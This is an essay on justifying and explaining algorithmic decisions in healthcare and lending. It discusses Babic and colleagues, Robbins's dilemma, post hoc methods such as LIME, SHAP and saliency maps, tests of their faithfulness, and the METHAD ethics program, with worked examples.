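Babic and colleagues accept that a justification may concern the outcome, the process that led to it, or both, and they expect the right balance to vary with the setting. In another of their examples, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients in a flu outbreak and later finds that it refused Black patients four times as often as white patients. The principle of treating the sickest still holds if the white patients really were sicker, but it may not if the hospital was failing to recognise illness in Black patients. Staff could investigate this by finding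 out what happened to the refused patients, without knowing how the system measured sickness.

Suppose the hospital responds by switching to treating the poorest patients, most of whom are Black. The total treated from each group now looks balanced. Yet a sick patient who arrived after the switch could fairly complain that the hospital would have treated him if he had come a week earlier. Babic and colleagues say the hospital would at least have to disclose the change and give its reason, which might itself need justifying. Someone who saw only the final totals would not know about the change.

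### When the process matters

A rule against considering race governs how the system makes its decision. If the system used Tom's race to put him 57th, it broke the rule, even if his need and prospects warranted exactly that place. A list of good reasons for placing him 57th therefore cannot settle whether the system used his race.

The organ formula that penalises owners of red sports cars raises the same problem. Suppose half the patients with a certain medical profile get an organ within a year, but only 45 percent of those with red sports cars do. A hospital would need records of about 1,560 such owners, and as many similar patients without a red sports car, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level. Meanwhile it could defend each owner's place with medical reasons, because medical facts account for most of the score. Someone who read the formula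 would find the penalty at once. Babic and colleagues accept that learning how a process works can be enough to make people distrust it. But then a good justification is not enough to make a system trustworthy, because this formula would have seemed justifiable until somebody read it.

They make a similar concession about appeals, granting in a footnote that evidence of a bribe to the trial judge would be relevant, though they call this an extreme exception. If the bribed judge wrote an impeccable opinion, its arguments would be as good as an honest judge's, so the bribe must matter because of what it reveals about how she reached her decision. Appeal courts can usually ignore motives partly because other rules deal with them, such as the rule that judges must withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest. A hospital that buys a black box has to create such safeguards itself.

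Babic and colleagues could reasonably reply that all of this belongs to the justification. They already allow a justification to concern the process, and the rules against counting race and taking bribes are normative reasons that apply to processes. On this reading, a reviewer needs evidence of which considerations the system used, but not a full account of how it combined them. The hospital can often get that evidence without examining the system's internal workings. It can change the race in Tom's record, run the system again and see whether he moves. The same test would expose the sports car penalty with a single patient. It is less useful for finding stand-ins for race, such as a postcode, because the tester has to think of them first.

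The reply succeeds, but it narrows the original claim. The fact that race moved Tom down the queue helps explain his place in it, and Babic and colleagues said a justification could do without that sort of information. They were right that such information is not itself a justification, but reviewers need it as evidence to find out whether a proposed justification is true of this system.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks an explanation should both describe a decision and justify it. Stanford Rewired's *Here’s How to Build Trust in Algorithms* illustrates her view with the case of Loomis, a defendant who received a high-risk label. An explanation of the label might cite his criminal record, but to be satisfactory it would also have to include the claim that a criminal record is a suitable indicator of whether someone will reoffend. Without that claim, Loomis would know what counted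 against him but not why it should have. If he were given only a general defence of using criminal records, he would not know whether the assessment had relied on his record or on something else.

### Reasons composed after the event

People who already know the outcome when they write a justification may be able to find reasons for almost anything. Suppose a hospital ranks two patients for a kidney by tossing a coin, but accepts five considerations as relevant: need, chance of success, fitness for surgery, expected years of life and time spent waiting. If the considerations are independent and each is equally likely to favour either patient, at least one will support the result 31 times out of 32. A hospital free to choose which consideration to mention could therefore nearly always give a true and relevant reason for a decision it made by chance.

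A better justification would weigh all five considerations, but a committee can adjust the weights to suit the result unless they are already fixed. Publishing the weights before the system ranks anyone would prevent this. Apart from ties, only one order of the two patients would then be justifiable, and a reviewer would catch the coin-tossing hospital in about half the pairs she checked. Babic and colleagues leave open how to balance competing moral theories, which is understandable in a general account. A hospital has to settle the balance, because otherwise it could justify whichever order it produced.

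Whoever writes the justification may also want it to succeed. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, point out that most research on explanations assumes designers want to reveal a system's weaknesses, but designers facing an audit may not. The same concern applies to justifications. The paper suggests that figures for a whole system may be more useful than explanations for judging whether its decisions are fair overall. Such figures could show that Black patients wait longer than white patients with the same medical need, however well the hospital defended each patient's place on the waiting list.

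Babic and colleagues think that requiring a justification acts as a check on power, even though people can write false ones, because it forces the decision-maker to say something that others can attack. If the hospital says it treated the poorest patients first, the public can ask whether that was right, and anyone with access to the records can check whether it was true. Writing a justification also gives people a chance to stop and think, and it can show respect to a patient the hospital has refused. But Babic and colleagues warn that a justification can also merely placate people and suppress criticism. Its effect probably depends on whether anyone can compare it with the hospital's other decisions. Tom might see nothing wrong with the claim that longer-waiting patients came first until he learned that his neighbour, who had waited longer than he had, was 80th.

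A justification would be more useful to reviewers if it were harder to write for bad decisions than for good ones. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, hope that this will be true of some medical software. They describe a black box with a second program that writes a medical justification for each output. Similar programs already do this for pictures of birds, justifying the label "Western Grebe" by pointing to a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and red eyes. If the justification for a medical recommendation sounds like nonsense to a trained physician, she has reason to suspect that the black box has made a mistake.

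Whether she should depends on how often the second program writes a convincing justification for a wrong answer. Suppose the black box is right 90 percent of the time, and the second program writes a convincing justification for 95 percent of the right answers. If it also writes one for 90 percent of the wrong answers, a convincing justification raises the chance that an answer is right only from 90 percent to 90.5 percent. If it writes one for just 30 percent of the wrong answers, that chance rises to nearly 97 percent, and an answer with an unconvincing justification is more likely wrong than right.

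Muralidharan and colleagues use the pneumonia model as their example, since a physician would reject the claim that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. But a program that writes justifications does not have to mention asthma. For a young patient with asthma whose breathing is currently stable, it could recommend treatment at home because of the patient's age and normal oxygen levels. Both reasons would be true and medically acceptable, and the doctor would not learn that the model had lowered its risk estimate because of the asthma.

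Muralidharan and colleagues note that medical knowledge is incomplete, so a doctor who ignored a black box's recommendations whenever they lacked a plausible justification would sometimes reject the best treatment. They still see value in justifications, because a doctor who understands a condition can adapt when something unexpected happens, whereas a black box may be reliable only in circumstances like those in which it was tested. They consider letting the patient choose between the treatment the doctor can justify and the one the more reliable system recommends. But this would not work when the patient is unconscious or when the hospital must decide which of two patients to treat.

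Savulescu also co-wrote the 2026 argument, which is more sceptical about handing moral justification to machines. Babic and colleagues say that the facts on which developers train a system cannot determine which ethical principle it should follow. Developers could use public opinion instead, as the Moral Machine researchers did when they drew conclusions from players' choices about whom a self-driving car should save. But majorities can be wrong, and slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it.

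This is a good argument against letting a machine decide which principle is correct, but a weaker one against letting it draft reasons for people to assess. If a judge's motives have no bearing on the quality of her arguments, it should not matter whether a machine wrote a sound argument either. The stronger objection to automation comes from the paper's own account of what justifications are for. When a program writes a justification for every refusal and a clerk sends it out, nobody at the hospital has thought about whether the refusal is justified.

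### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explanations should apply to particular decisions and not to whoever or whatever makes them. He is objecting to philosophers' frequent demand for explainable systems. He doesn't mind if his daughter can't say why she suddenly started dancing, but he expects a reason when she hits her brother. In the same way, a bank's fraud detector can lock a credit card without an explanation because the customer can confirm the purchase, but a refused loan calls for one because it can change the course of somebody's life. Babic and colleagues similarly see no point in justifying each prediction by a system that trades shares at high speed, but they think a patient may have a right to a justification when a hospital is distributing scarce care. For cases in between, they suggest giving justifications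 on request.

They regard their theory as a way of doing what Robbins proposes, because a justification concerns the decision, not the system that made it. But Robbins wants to know which considerations contributed to a decision, so that a person can judge whether those considerations justify it. He imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look balanced. Even if it turned out to be the best move available, nobody should take his advice on the next one. Likewise, if an algorithm labels a man a dangerous criminal because of his race, that explanation doesn't justify the label, even if he is dangerous.

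Both works compare explanations with what parents ask of children, and the comparison supports Robbins's view. When his daughter hits her brother, Robbins wants an answer like "he took my favorite stuffed animal", not a report that she raised her right arm and moved it forward quickly. That answer gives her motivating reason, which may or may not be a good one. Babic and colleagues imagine a child who throws a rock at a window, and say the parent wants a normative reason, not a description of how the child bent down and picked up the rock. But a description of movements is not a motivating reason either. Most parents would want to know what the child was actually thinking, and would not be satisfied by a respectable excuse invented afterwards.

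Robbins draws a stricter conclusion than Babic and colleagues. He thinks that if a decision requires an explanation, nobody should leave it to machine learning. He argues that an explanation is useful only if a person can check whether the considerations in it are acceptable. If people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. For example, a bank that knows it should look at an applicant's debts and savings, and not at his height or skin colour, can write a program that does so. If people don't know which considerations are acceptable, they can't check the explanation.

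A system might also discover a consideration that nobody had thought of. Robbins imagines a diagnostic program that relies on a very specific eye colour. Doctors could not tell at first whether this was acceptable, so they would have to test whether the colour indicates the disease. If it does, he says, they can add it to an ordinary program, and the machine learning is again unnecessary.

Babic and colleagues answer that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only by their college grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that best predicts talent. This answers the dilemma as Robbins states it. However, a formula that combines two numbers is usually short enough to read, so the example justifies using machine learning but not black boxes.

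Explanations can be worth checking even when a system is too complicated for anyone to have written by hand, because people can recognise an unacceptable consideration without having a complete list of the acceptable ones. Someone can object to the red sports car without a full theory of organ allocation, and a bank manager who has never seen a certain spending pattern used in lending can still reject an explanation that cites the applicant's height. But checking an explanation is useful only if it reports what the system really used. With a network like Stanford's, the hospital has to infer that from how the scores change when the inputs do.

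## Explanations computed from a model's behaviour

The most widely used explanation methods change a model's inputs, record how the output changes, and summarise the results as a short account of one decision. LIME and SHAP can do this for almost any model. Saliency maps do it for images, usually using the network's weights as well, and counterfactual methods search for a change to the inputs that would reverse the decision.

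### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple formula to a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one case. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a bank refuses Steve a loan. LIME makes many altered copies of his application, runs each through the bank's model, and looks for a linear formula that gives nearly the same scores. Copies that resemble the real application count for more. If f is the bank's model, g the simple formula, z an altered copy and π(z) its closeness to Steve's application, LIME chooses the g that minimises

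Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

plus a penalty for using many features. The weights in g are the explanation. A large negative weight on debt means that, for someone like Steve, more debt lowers the score.

A formula that approximates the model well near Steve's case may not do so for anyone else. Suppose a hospital model's risk score is the square of a patient's age divided by 10,000. An 80-year-old scores 0.64, and near that age the score rises by about 0.016 a year. LIME would report that rate, and a straight line with that slope predicts the model's score for an 82-year-old almost exactly. But the line gives a 40-year-old a score of about 0, when the model gives 0.16. Babic and colleagues explain the problem geometrically, noting that a straight line can touch a curve at one place but cannot follow it everywhere. This is a good reason not to reuse Steve's explanation for another applicant, though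 it does not show that the explanation is wrong about Steve.

### SHAP

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain or loss among the members of a group. It treats the features as the members and divides among them the difference between one patient's score and the average score. To do this, it adds the features one at a time in every possible order, measures how much the score changes when each is added, and averages those changes for each feature.

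In an invented example with two features, the average risk score is 0.30. For one patient, the score is 0.50 with only her frailty known, 0.40 with only her kidney function known, and 0.80 with both.

| Order | Frailty adds | Kidney function adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frailty first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Kidney function first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

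Frailty receives 0.30 and kidney function 0.20, which together with the average of 0.30 make up her score of 0.80. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the general formula for a model with d features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the average score when only the features in S are known. With two features, the fraction is always one half, as in the table.

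A model cannot run on a record with gaps, so SHAP fills in the unknown features from other people's records and averages the results. The choice of those people affects the explanation. If the hospital compared this patient only with other frail patients, whose kidney function varied as much as everyone else's, SHAP would attribute nothing to frailty and 0.30 to kidney function. Both calculations are correct, because one explains why she scored higher than the average patient and the other explains why she scored higher than the average frail patient.

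A reviewer can see from the original figures that frailty raised this patient's score more than kidney function did, but she needs a separate argument to decide whether frailty should count, just as the use of Loomis's criminal record needed one.

### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to mark the regions that most influenced the output. The simplest kind colours each pixel by |∂f/∂x|, which is how fast the score f would change if the pixel's brightness x changed slightly. Occlusion maps show how far the score falls when each patch of the image is blurred in turn. Grad-CAM, a popular method for medical images, combines the patterns that the network detects in its last layers, so it marks coarse patches rather than single pixels.

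A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest case that the system would have decided otherwise. For a person with features x, it is the x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Suppose a bank approves a loan when an applicant's income minus twice their debt is at least £15,000. Someone with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 falls £5,000 short, and could qualify by earning £5,000 more or owing £2,500 less. The change in debt is smaller in pounds, but the change in income is smaller in percentage terms (17 percent rather than 25). If a counterfactual explanation reports only the smallest change, the reason the applicant hears therefore depends on which measure the bank chooses. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that counterfactuals and LIME can reveal errors near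 a person's case but do not give sufficient grounds for overturning the decision.

### Rudin's argument about faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. For a saliency map, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines this as marking every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A faithful map may look absurd to a doctor. For example, if a network detects pneumonia from a label in the corner of the X-ray, the map should mark that label.

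Cynthia Rudin argues that no post hoc explanation can be completely faithful. As Hatherley and colleagues report her argument, an explanation that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and Rudin concludes that such an explanation must be wrong.

Her argument works against explanations meant to reproduce the whole model. But the figure of 0.30 for frailty covers only one patient and one comparison group, and it can be exactly right even though nobody could run the model from it. So her argument proves that an explanation leaves something out, not that what it includes is false. People have to test whether the included part is true, because they usually cannot tell by looking at it.

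### Testing the maps

One way to test a saliency map is to remove the regions it marks and check whether the model's score falls. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) applied this test to three types of neural network that separate malignant from benign lesions on mammograms. Jaheen replaced between 1 and 20 percent of the breast's pixels with values blended from their neighbours, once starting with the pixels the map ranked highest and once starting with the lowest. If a map is faithful, removing its highest-ranked pixels should lower the score more, and this happened for 94 to 99 percent of the images. This is a modest standard, because a map passes if its ranking is somewhat better than the same ranking reversed.

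The same maps often missed the cancer. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumour, or within 5 millimetres of it, in 58 percent of images of less dense breasts and 44 percent of images of dense ones. About half of this gap disappeared when Jaheen compared similar cases, mainly because dense breasts more often had calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that the maps were worse at locating. The rest was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Jaheen also filled in each lesion with surrounding tissue and found that the networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts. A map that misses a tumour may therefore be an accurate picture of a network that relied too little on the tumour.

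Another test runs an explanation method on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain areas that appeared to respond to human emotions. The paper looks for the same kind of mistake in probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on the language model BERT could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Their success was therefore not good evidence that BERT had learned to make the distinction.

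Julius Adebayo and colleagues had already used this test on saliency maps in 2018, and found that some methods gave reassuring maps for untrained networks. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) explains the reasoning: if an explanation stays the same when the weights are random, it probably isn't informative about how the model decides. According to *RoentMod* (2025), such a map may only be picking up patterns in the images, such as edges. A chest X-ray has clear edges around the heart and lungs, so a map that traced them would look medically sensible whatever the network had learned.

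Some saliency maps pass the randomisation test. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) randomised the final layer of two chest X-ray networks. The Grad-CAM maps lost nearly all resemblance to the originals, so they depended on what the networks had learned. The researchers then tested whether the maps could warn a doctor that a particular output was wrong.

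Chapagai and colleagues trained both networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a given finding, such as an enlarged heart. Between 47 and 66 percent of the flagged findings were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, as a sign of whether the explanation was anatomically plausible.

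At the hospital that supplied the training data, plausibility was almost useless for spotting false alarms. It scored 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each network's confidence, measured by how far a score was from the threshold, did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. In Hanoi, plausibility helped with one of the networks, but confidence helped more. Keeping the most confident half of that network's flags cut the share of false alarms from 57 to 42 percent, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps cut it to 50 percent. At the original hospital, the same selection by plausibility slightly increased the share of false alarms.

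A radiologist might notice things this measure misses, since a map can concentrate on the chest and still mark the wrong part of it. But the result undermines the common assumption that a map in roughly the right place suggests a correct answer. It also means a hospital cannot assume the relation between maps and errors will be the same as it was where the developers tested the system.

### Shortcuts that explanations miss

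Reviewers especially want explanations to expose shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that accuracy tests often miss shortcuts because the test data contain the same cues. For example, a network that relies on a hospital's label on its X-rays will do well on any test set from that hospital.

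Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 study, also led by Adebayo, which found that post hoc explanations may fail to detect a model's use of shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that even when a model uses a shortcut consistently, the explanation of a given case may not show it. If a shortcut were visible in one saliency map out of 20, a doctor who looked at ten maps would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who looked at 200 would expect to see it about ten times, enough to notice a pattern.

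Explanations are therefore more promising for auditing a model than for checking one patient's result. *RoentMod* reports that researchers have found visible shortcuts in medical images this way, but that experts had to go through large sets of maps by hand. A method called SpRAy reduces this work by grouping similar maps, so an expert can look for groups that suggest the model is using a strange strategy.

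Some shortcuts would not be obvious even in a faithful heat map, because it shows where the important pixels are but not whether the network used the texture of the tissue there or only its outline. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) tested this more directly, by changing the scans and training networks again. The researchers took brain scans from which software had removed the skull and converted some of them to pure black and white, which discards the shades of grey that distinguish one kind of tissue from another. Networks trained on these scans did about as well as networks trained on the greyscale ones, which suggests that the discarded detail had contributed little to the diagnosis.

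### Different explanations for the same result

Hildt discusses a study in which Shad and colleagues trained three networks to detect stages of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each was right more than 82 percent of the time. The brain regions that LIME marked for the three networks partly overlapped, but some were unique to each network. Hildt finds this counterintuitive, since medical knowledge suggests that the same regions should matter every time.

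The disagreement does not prove that LIME was unfaithful, because many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data and may use different evidence. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that such models often yield conflicting explanations of which features mattered. But *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that different explanations do not prove that the models work differently, because the explanations are themselves approximations. A doctor who sees three maps therefore cannot tell whether the networks use different evidence or LIME has misdescribed one of them.

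Hwang and colleagues removed this ambiguity by running SHAP again on the same model and the same case. In one example, a model rejects Alice's loan application. The main factors in the first run are the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second, they are her savings, her current account and her credit history, so Alice would get a completely different explanation of what had counted against her. Runs can differ because programs estimate SHAP values from samples of feature sets. An exact calculation for a model with 46 features, as many as Epic's End-of-Life Index has, would involve about 35 trillion sets for each feature.

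Her case is extreme. On the same German credit data and with the same type of neural network, the leading feature kept its place in about 96 percent of runs. But on a larger set of 45,000 credit records, the leading feature differed in 43 percent of the pairs of runs that Hwang and colleagues compared. Sampling errors can more easily change a ranking when features have similar values. In the frailty example, errors of 0.02 would not change the order of 0.30 and 0.20, but they could reverse 0.26 and 0.24. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with a fixed summary of the data, the results became much more stable, but the top three features often differed from those calculated using all the training records.

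Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. A model might flag any patient whose record contains either of two codes for cancer. If a patient has both, deleting one leaves the flag in place, so a method that deletes one item at a time would report that neither code mattered. SHAP would give each code half the credit if it compared this patient with patients who had neither. Something similar may explain why no single deletion made much difference to the 81-year-old's score of 0.946. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a small network that likewise has two routes to the same output to show that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well.

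These disagreements arise without any intent to mislead. But *Position* (2026) notes that people can also manipulate explanations while leaving a model's output nearly unchanged. Someone could therefore use an explanation to conceal a factor in the decision.

### The case for approximations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argue that they can still be useful. They quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who observes that scientists gain understanding from models and idealisations that are literally false. A physicist who ignores friction can still predict roughly where a ball will land. Similarly, a doctor who knows which features influence a system may be able to predict how its output would change if the patient's data changed. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved people's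 ability to make such predictions. They think a doctor with this ability has some causal understanding of the system, and so can better judge how much weight to give its advice. Whether she then makes better decisions is a separate question.

Prediction also helps to distinguish an approximate explanation from a rationalisation. In another of their examples, a manager rejects an improvement to the company's equipment, saying there is no money for it, but is really worried about how it would affect the manager's own job. The lack of money is genuine and may justify the refusal. But it is a poor guide to the manager's behaviour, because the manager would still refuse if the money arrived. A hospital can test what LIME or SHAP reports about frailty by changing that entry and running the model again, just as it could test whether race affected Tom's place in the queue.

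This is a good reply to critics who think an explanation is worthless unless it describes the model's real workings. The comparison with science is less reassuring in practice, because physicists know roughly when they can ignore friction, while a doctor who receives a LIME explanation usually does not know how different a patient could be before the explanation fails. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating each explanation as a simplified model, stating which questions it should answer, and reporting its average error on them. In the invented example of age and risk, the line would have almost no error for patients between 78 and 82 and an error of 0.16 for a patient of 40. A supplier could print that age range beside the explanation. Hwang and colleagues also recommend reporting the results of several runs, which would at least have warned Alice not to rely on the first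 list.

### Models that people can read

Rudin's alternative is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Hildt lists linear and logistic regression, decision trees and sets of rules among the suitable types. Such a model serves as its own explanation, so no approximation is needed. The researchers who caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma could read its rules directly, without relying on a second program to describe them correctly.

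Babic and colleagues approve of interpretable models where developers can build them, but say this is difficult for images and text. A simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be hard to find, and in some cases may not exist. Much depends on whether a few quantities can capture what matters in the data. Patient records often suit simple models because doctors already understand entries such as diagnoses and blood tests. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a table of weights for a million pixels would be no easier to understand than a neural network.

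Short formulas can mislead readers too. If a model uses both age and frailty, the weight on frailty describes its effect among people of the same age, and may be small even though frail patients die much more often than others. Several readable models may also be equally accurate but give frailty different weights, and reading them would not show which one a hospital ought to use.

Before accepting a black-box mortality score based on patient records, a hospital should still ask the supplier to show how much accuracy a readable model would lose. For scans, there may be no readable model good enough for comparison. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals in that position monitor the network's confidence, rather than its heat maps, for signs that it is making mistakes.

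## Systems with moral principles written into them

Developers can also build readable models for moral questions by giving the system parts that represent moral principles, so that anyone can read how much each principle counts. METHAD, the medical ethics program whose developers compared its advice with the judgments of ethicists, works this way. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a proof of concept. The program advises on whether to give or continue a treatment, and its answer is a number from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour).

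Meier and colleagues ruled out deep neural networks because nobody can say what the individual units stand for. They also decided against a list of explicit rules, because rules treat statements as either true or false and ethics committees often need something in between. They chose a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram of named concepts (nodes) joined by arrows. Each arrow has a weight that represents how strongly one concept raises or lowers another. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 arrows. Three of the nodes are beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (not harming the patient) and autonomy (the patient's right to decide). These come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. METHAD leaves out the book's fourth principle, justice.

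A user of METHAD fills in about twenty items, such as how much life the treatment might add, how likely that is, and whether the patient is an adult who can make the decision. A slider records whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one. METHAD therefore uses some of the patient's own values as premises, which Holm thought was necessary for shared decisions.

### One case, step by step

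At each step, every node adds up the values of the nodes that point to it, multiplied by the weights on the arrows, and an S-shaped curve converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the numbers stop changing. *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis* gives the standard rule for maps of this kind, which can be written for a single node j as

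Aⱼ(t + 1) = f( Σ wᵢⱼ × Aᵢ(t) ), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx))

Here Aᵢ(t) is the value of node i at step t, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the arrow from i to j, and λ sets the steepness of the curve.

Suppose a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion that would probably save her life. An invented map, much smaller than METHAD, has two fixed inputs: the expected benefit, at 0.9, and her capacity to decide, at 1. Benefit raises beneficence with a weight of 0.8. Capacity raises autonomy with a weight of 0.6, and autonomy raises a node called "follow her refusal", also with a weight of 0.6. Beneficence affects the recommendation to treat with a weight of 0.5, and "follow her refusal" affects it with a weight of −0.8. The other nodes start at 0, and λ is 5.

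| Step | Beneficence | Autonomy | Follow her refusal | Recommendation to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.21 |

The recommendation begins at 0.50 because the curve maps a total of 0 to 0.5. It rises when beneficence reaches it and falls one step later, when the refusal does. It settles at f(0.5 × 0.973 − 0.8 × 0.946) = f(−0.27) = 0.21. METHAD behaves similarly in Meier and colleagues' example of a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment. Its recommendation rises sharply at first because of the medical benefits, then drops until it is against treatment.

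### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can see from this arithmetic which principle decided the case, and by how much. Beneficence contributed 0.49 in favour of treatment and the refusal contributed 0.76 against it. Without the refusal, the recommendation would have been 0.92. If the weight on the refusal had been −0.5 instead of −0.8, the map would have narrowly favoured treating the patient against her will. A doctor who disagrees can therefore name the weight to change. Because these figures are the calculation itself, the doctor does not have to worry about whether they represent it faithfully.

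A reviewer can also notice what is missing from the diagram. Meier and colleagues point out that if users could not enter a loss in quality of life, the program would learn to recommend any treatment that prolonged life enough, even if it caused excruciating pain. Anyone who looked at the diagram could see that it had no node for quality of life.

Sensible weights can still produce bad advice. If the woman in the invented case is too confused to decide anything, her capacity is 0, but the recommendation is 0.30, which still means doctors should respect her refusal. The fault is in the curve, which turns autonomy's total of 0 into 0.5, so reading the weights would not reveal it. METHAD may not share this flaw in the small map, but it shows why a reviewer should run test cases as well as read the weights.

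METHAD's developers found a serious fault by running cases. When competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, the program's recommendations to treat them were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, explains that in the vast majority of training cases the patient also wanted the treatment, so the program had too few examples of autonomy overruling medical benefit. The developers added variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive.

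They could recognise this as a fault because the law gives competent adults the right to refuse treatment and most ethicists agree. If METHAD had given too much weight to one side of a question on which ethicists disagree, its advice might have looked like a reasonable opinion.

### What agreement with ethicists shows

Meier and colleagues needed cases with answers to train METHAD. They took 69 from published collections because they considered the decisions of clinical ethics committees the best available guide. They rejected court judgments, reasoning that what is legal is not always ethical, and opinion surveys, which they reasoned cannot capture the detail of a clinical case. A genetic algorithm used the cases to find the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose answers come closest to the ones supplied, combines them into new sets, and occasionally makes a random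 change.

They trained the program on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits and training ten models on each. On average, the models agreed with the ethicists in 92 percent of training cases and 75 percent of test cases. Their scores differed from the ethicists' by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing. The average difference is useful because agreement depends only on whether both scores fall on the same side of 0.5. A model's score of 0.55 agrees with an ethicists' score of 1, while 0.45 disagrees with 0.6, even though the second pair is closer.

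Agreement in the test cases averaged 75 percent but varied widely by topic. It was 92 percent when patients refused treatment, 60 percent when the issue was futile treatment, and 27 percent in mental health. The mental health figure is very uncertain because there were only three such cases, but a hospital would still be unwise to use METHAD in psychiatry.

These results show that a small map can reproduce many of the decisions ethicists make, including in cases it has not seen. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show the decisions are right. The test was also not fully independent, because when a published case came without a preferred solution, the team's own ethicists supplied the decision they thought a committee would most likely make. Ethicists on the team had also advised on which nodes to include and how to connect them, so some of the agreement may reflect views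 they brought to both the map and the test. A better test would have used a panel of outsiders who judged the cases without seeing the map.

A doctor who accepted METHAD's score because of the system's record would be practising moral deference. She could instead use the map to see how METHAD weighed the principles and decide whether she agrees. To do that, she needs to know what the nodes mean and why the weights have the values they do.

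### What the weights leave undefended

Labelling a node "autonomy" leaves open what counts as autonomy. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, call this kind of difficulty the Interpretation Problem, meaning that any symbol given to a machine has endless possible interpretations. In METHAD, much of the interpreting happens when the user fills in the form. The user rates the patient's capacity on a four-level scale, although doctors normally declare a patient either capable or not. Suppose a psychiatrist and a surgeon disagree about whether a woman with severe anorexia is capable of refusing food. Each would settle the hardest moral question in the case by choosing a rating, before the calculation began, and their different ratings could lead to different advice.

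Meier and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more as approval, but do not defend the figure. Under the standard rule, 0.5 is where the considerations for and against a treatment balance. A hospital might reasonably want more than an even balance before treating someone who objects. However, METHAD does report the score, so users can see when a case is close.

METHAD's designers explain that they left out justice because there is no consensus on how to distribute medical resources fairly, and countries' health systems follow different theories. Choosing one would have built a political position into the program. They also think distributive justice matters little in most discussions of individual patients. This is a reasonable limit for a first version, but the score doesn't include the cost of a treatment or the needs of other patients, so users have to consider these separately. For example,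 they could use METHAD to assess whether a patient would benefit from a new liver, but not to decide whether she should get it before someone else.

The weights are the hardest part to defend. The only justification training provides for autonomy's weight is that it helped to reproduce the ethicists' decisions, and other weights might have done so equally well. Each training set had about 46 of the original cases for setting 54 weights. The developers added variations of these cases, but the variations were not independent evidence. Comparing the learned weights with ethicists' suggestions, as Meier and colleagues recommend, would expose an absurd weight but would not settle whether a hospital should prefer 0.7 or 0.8.

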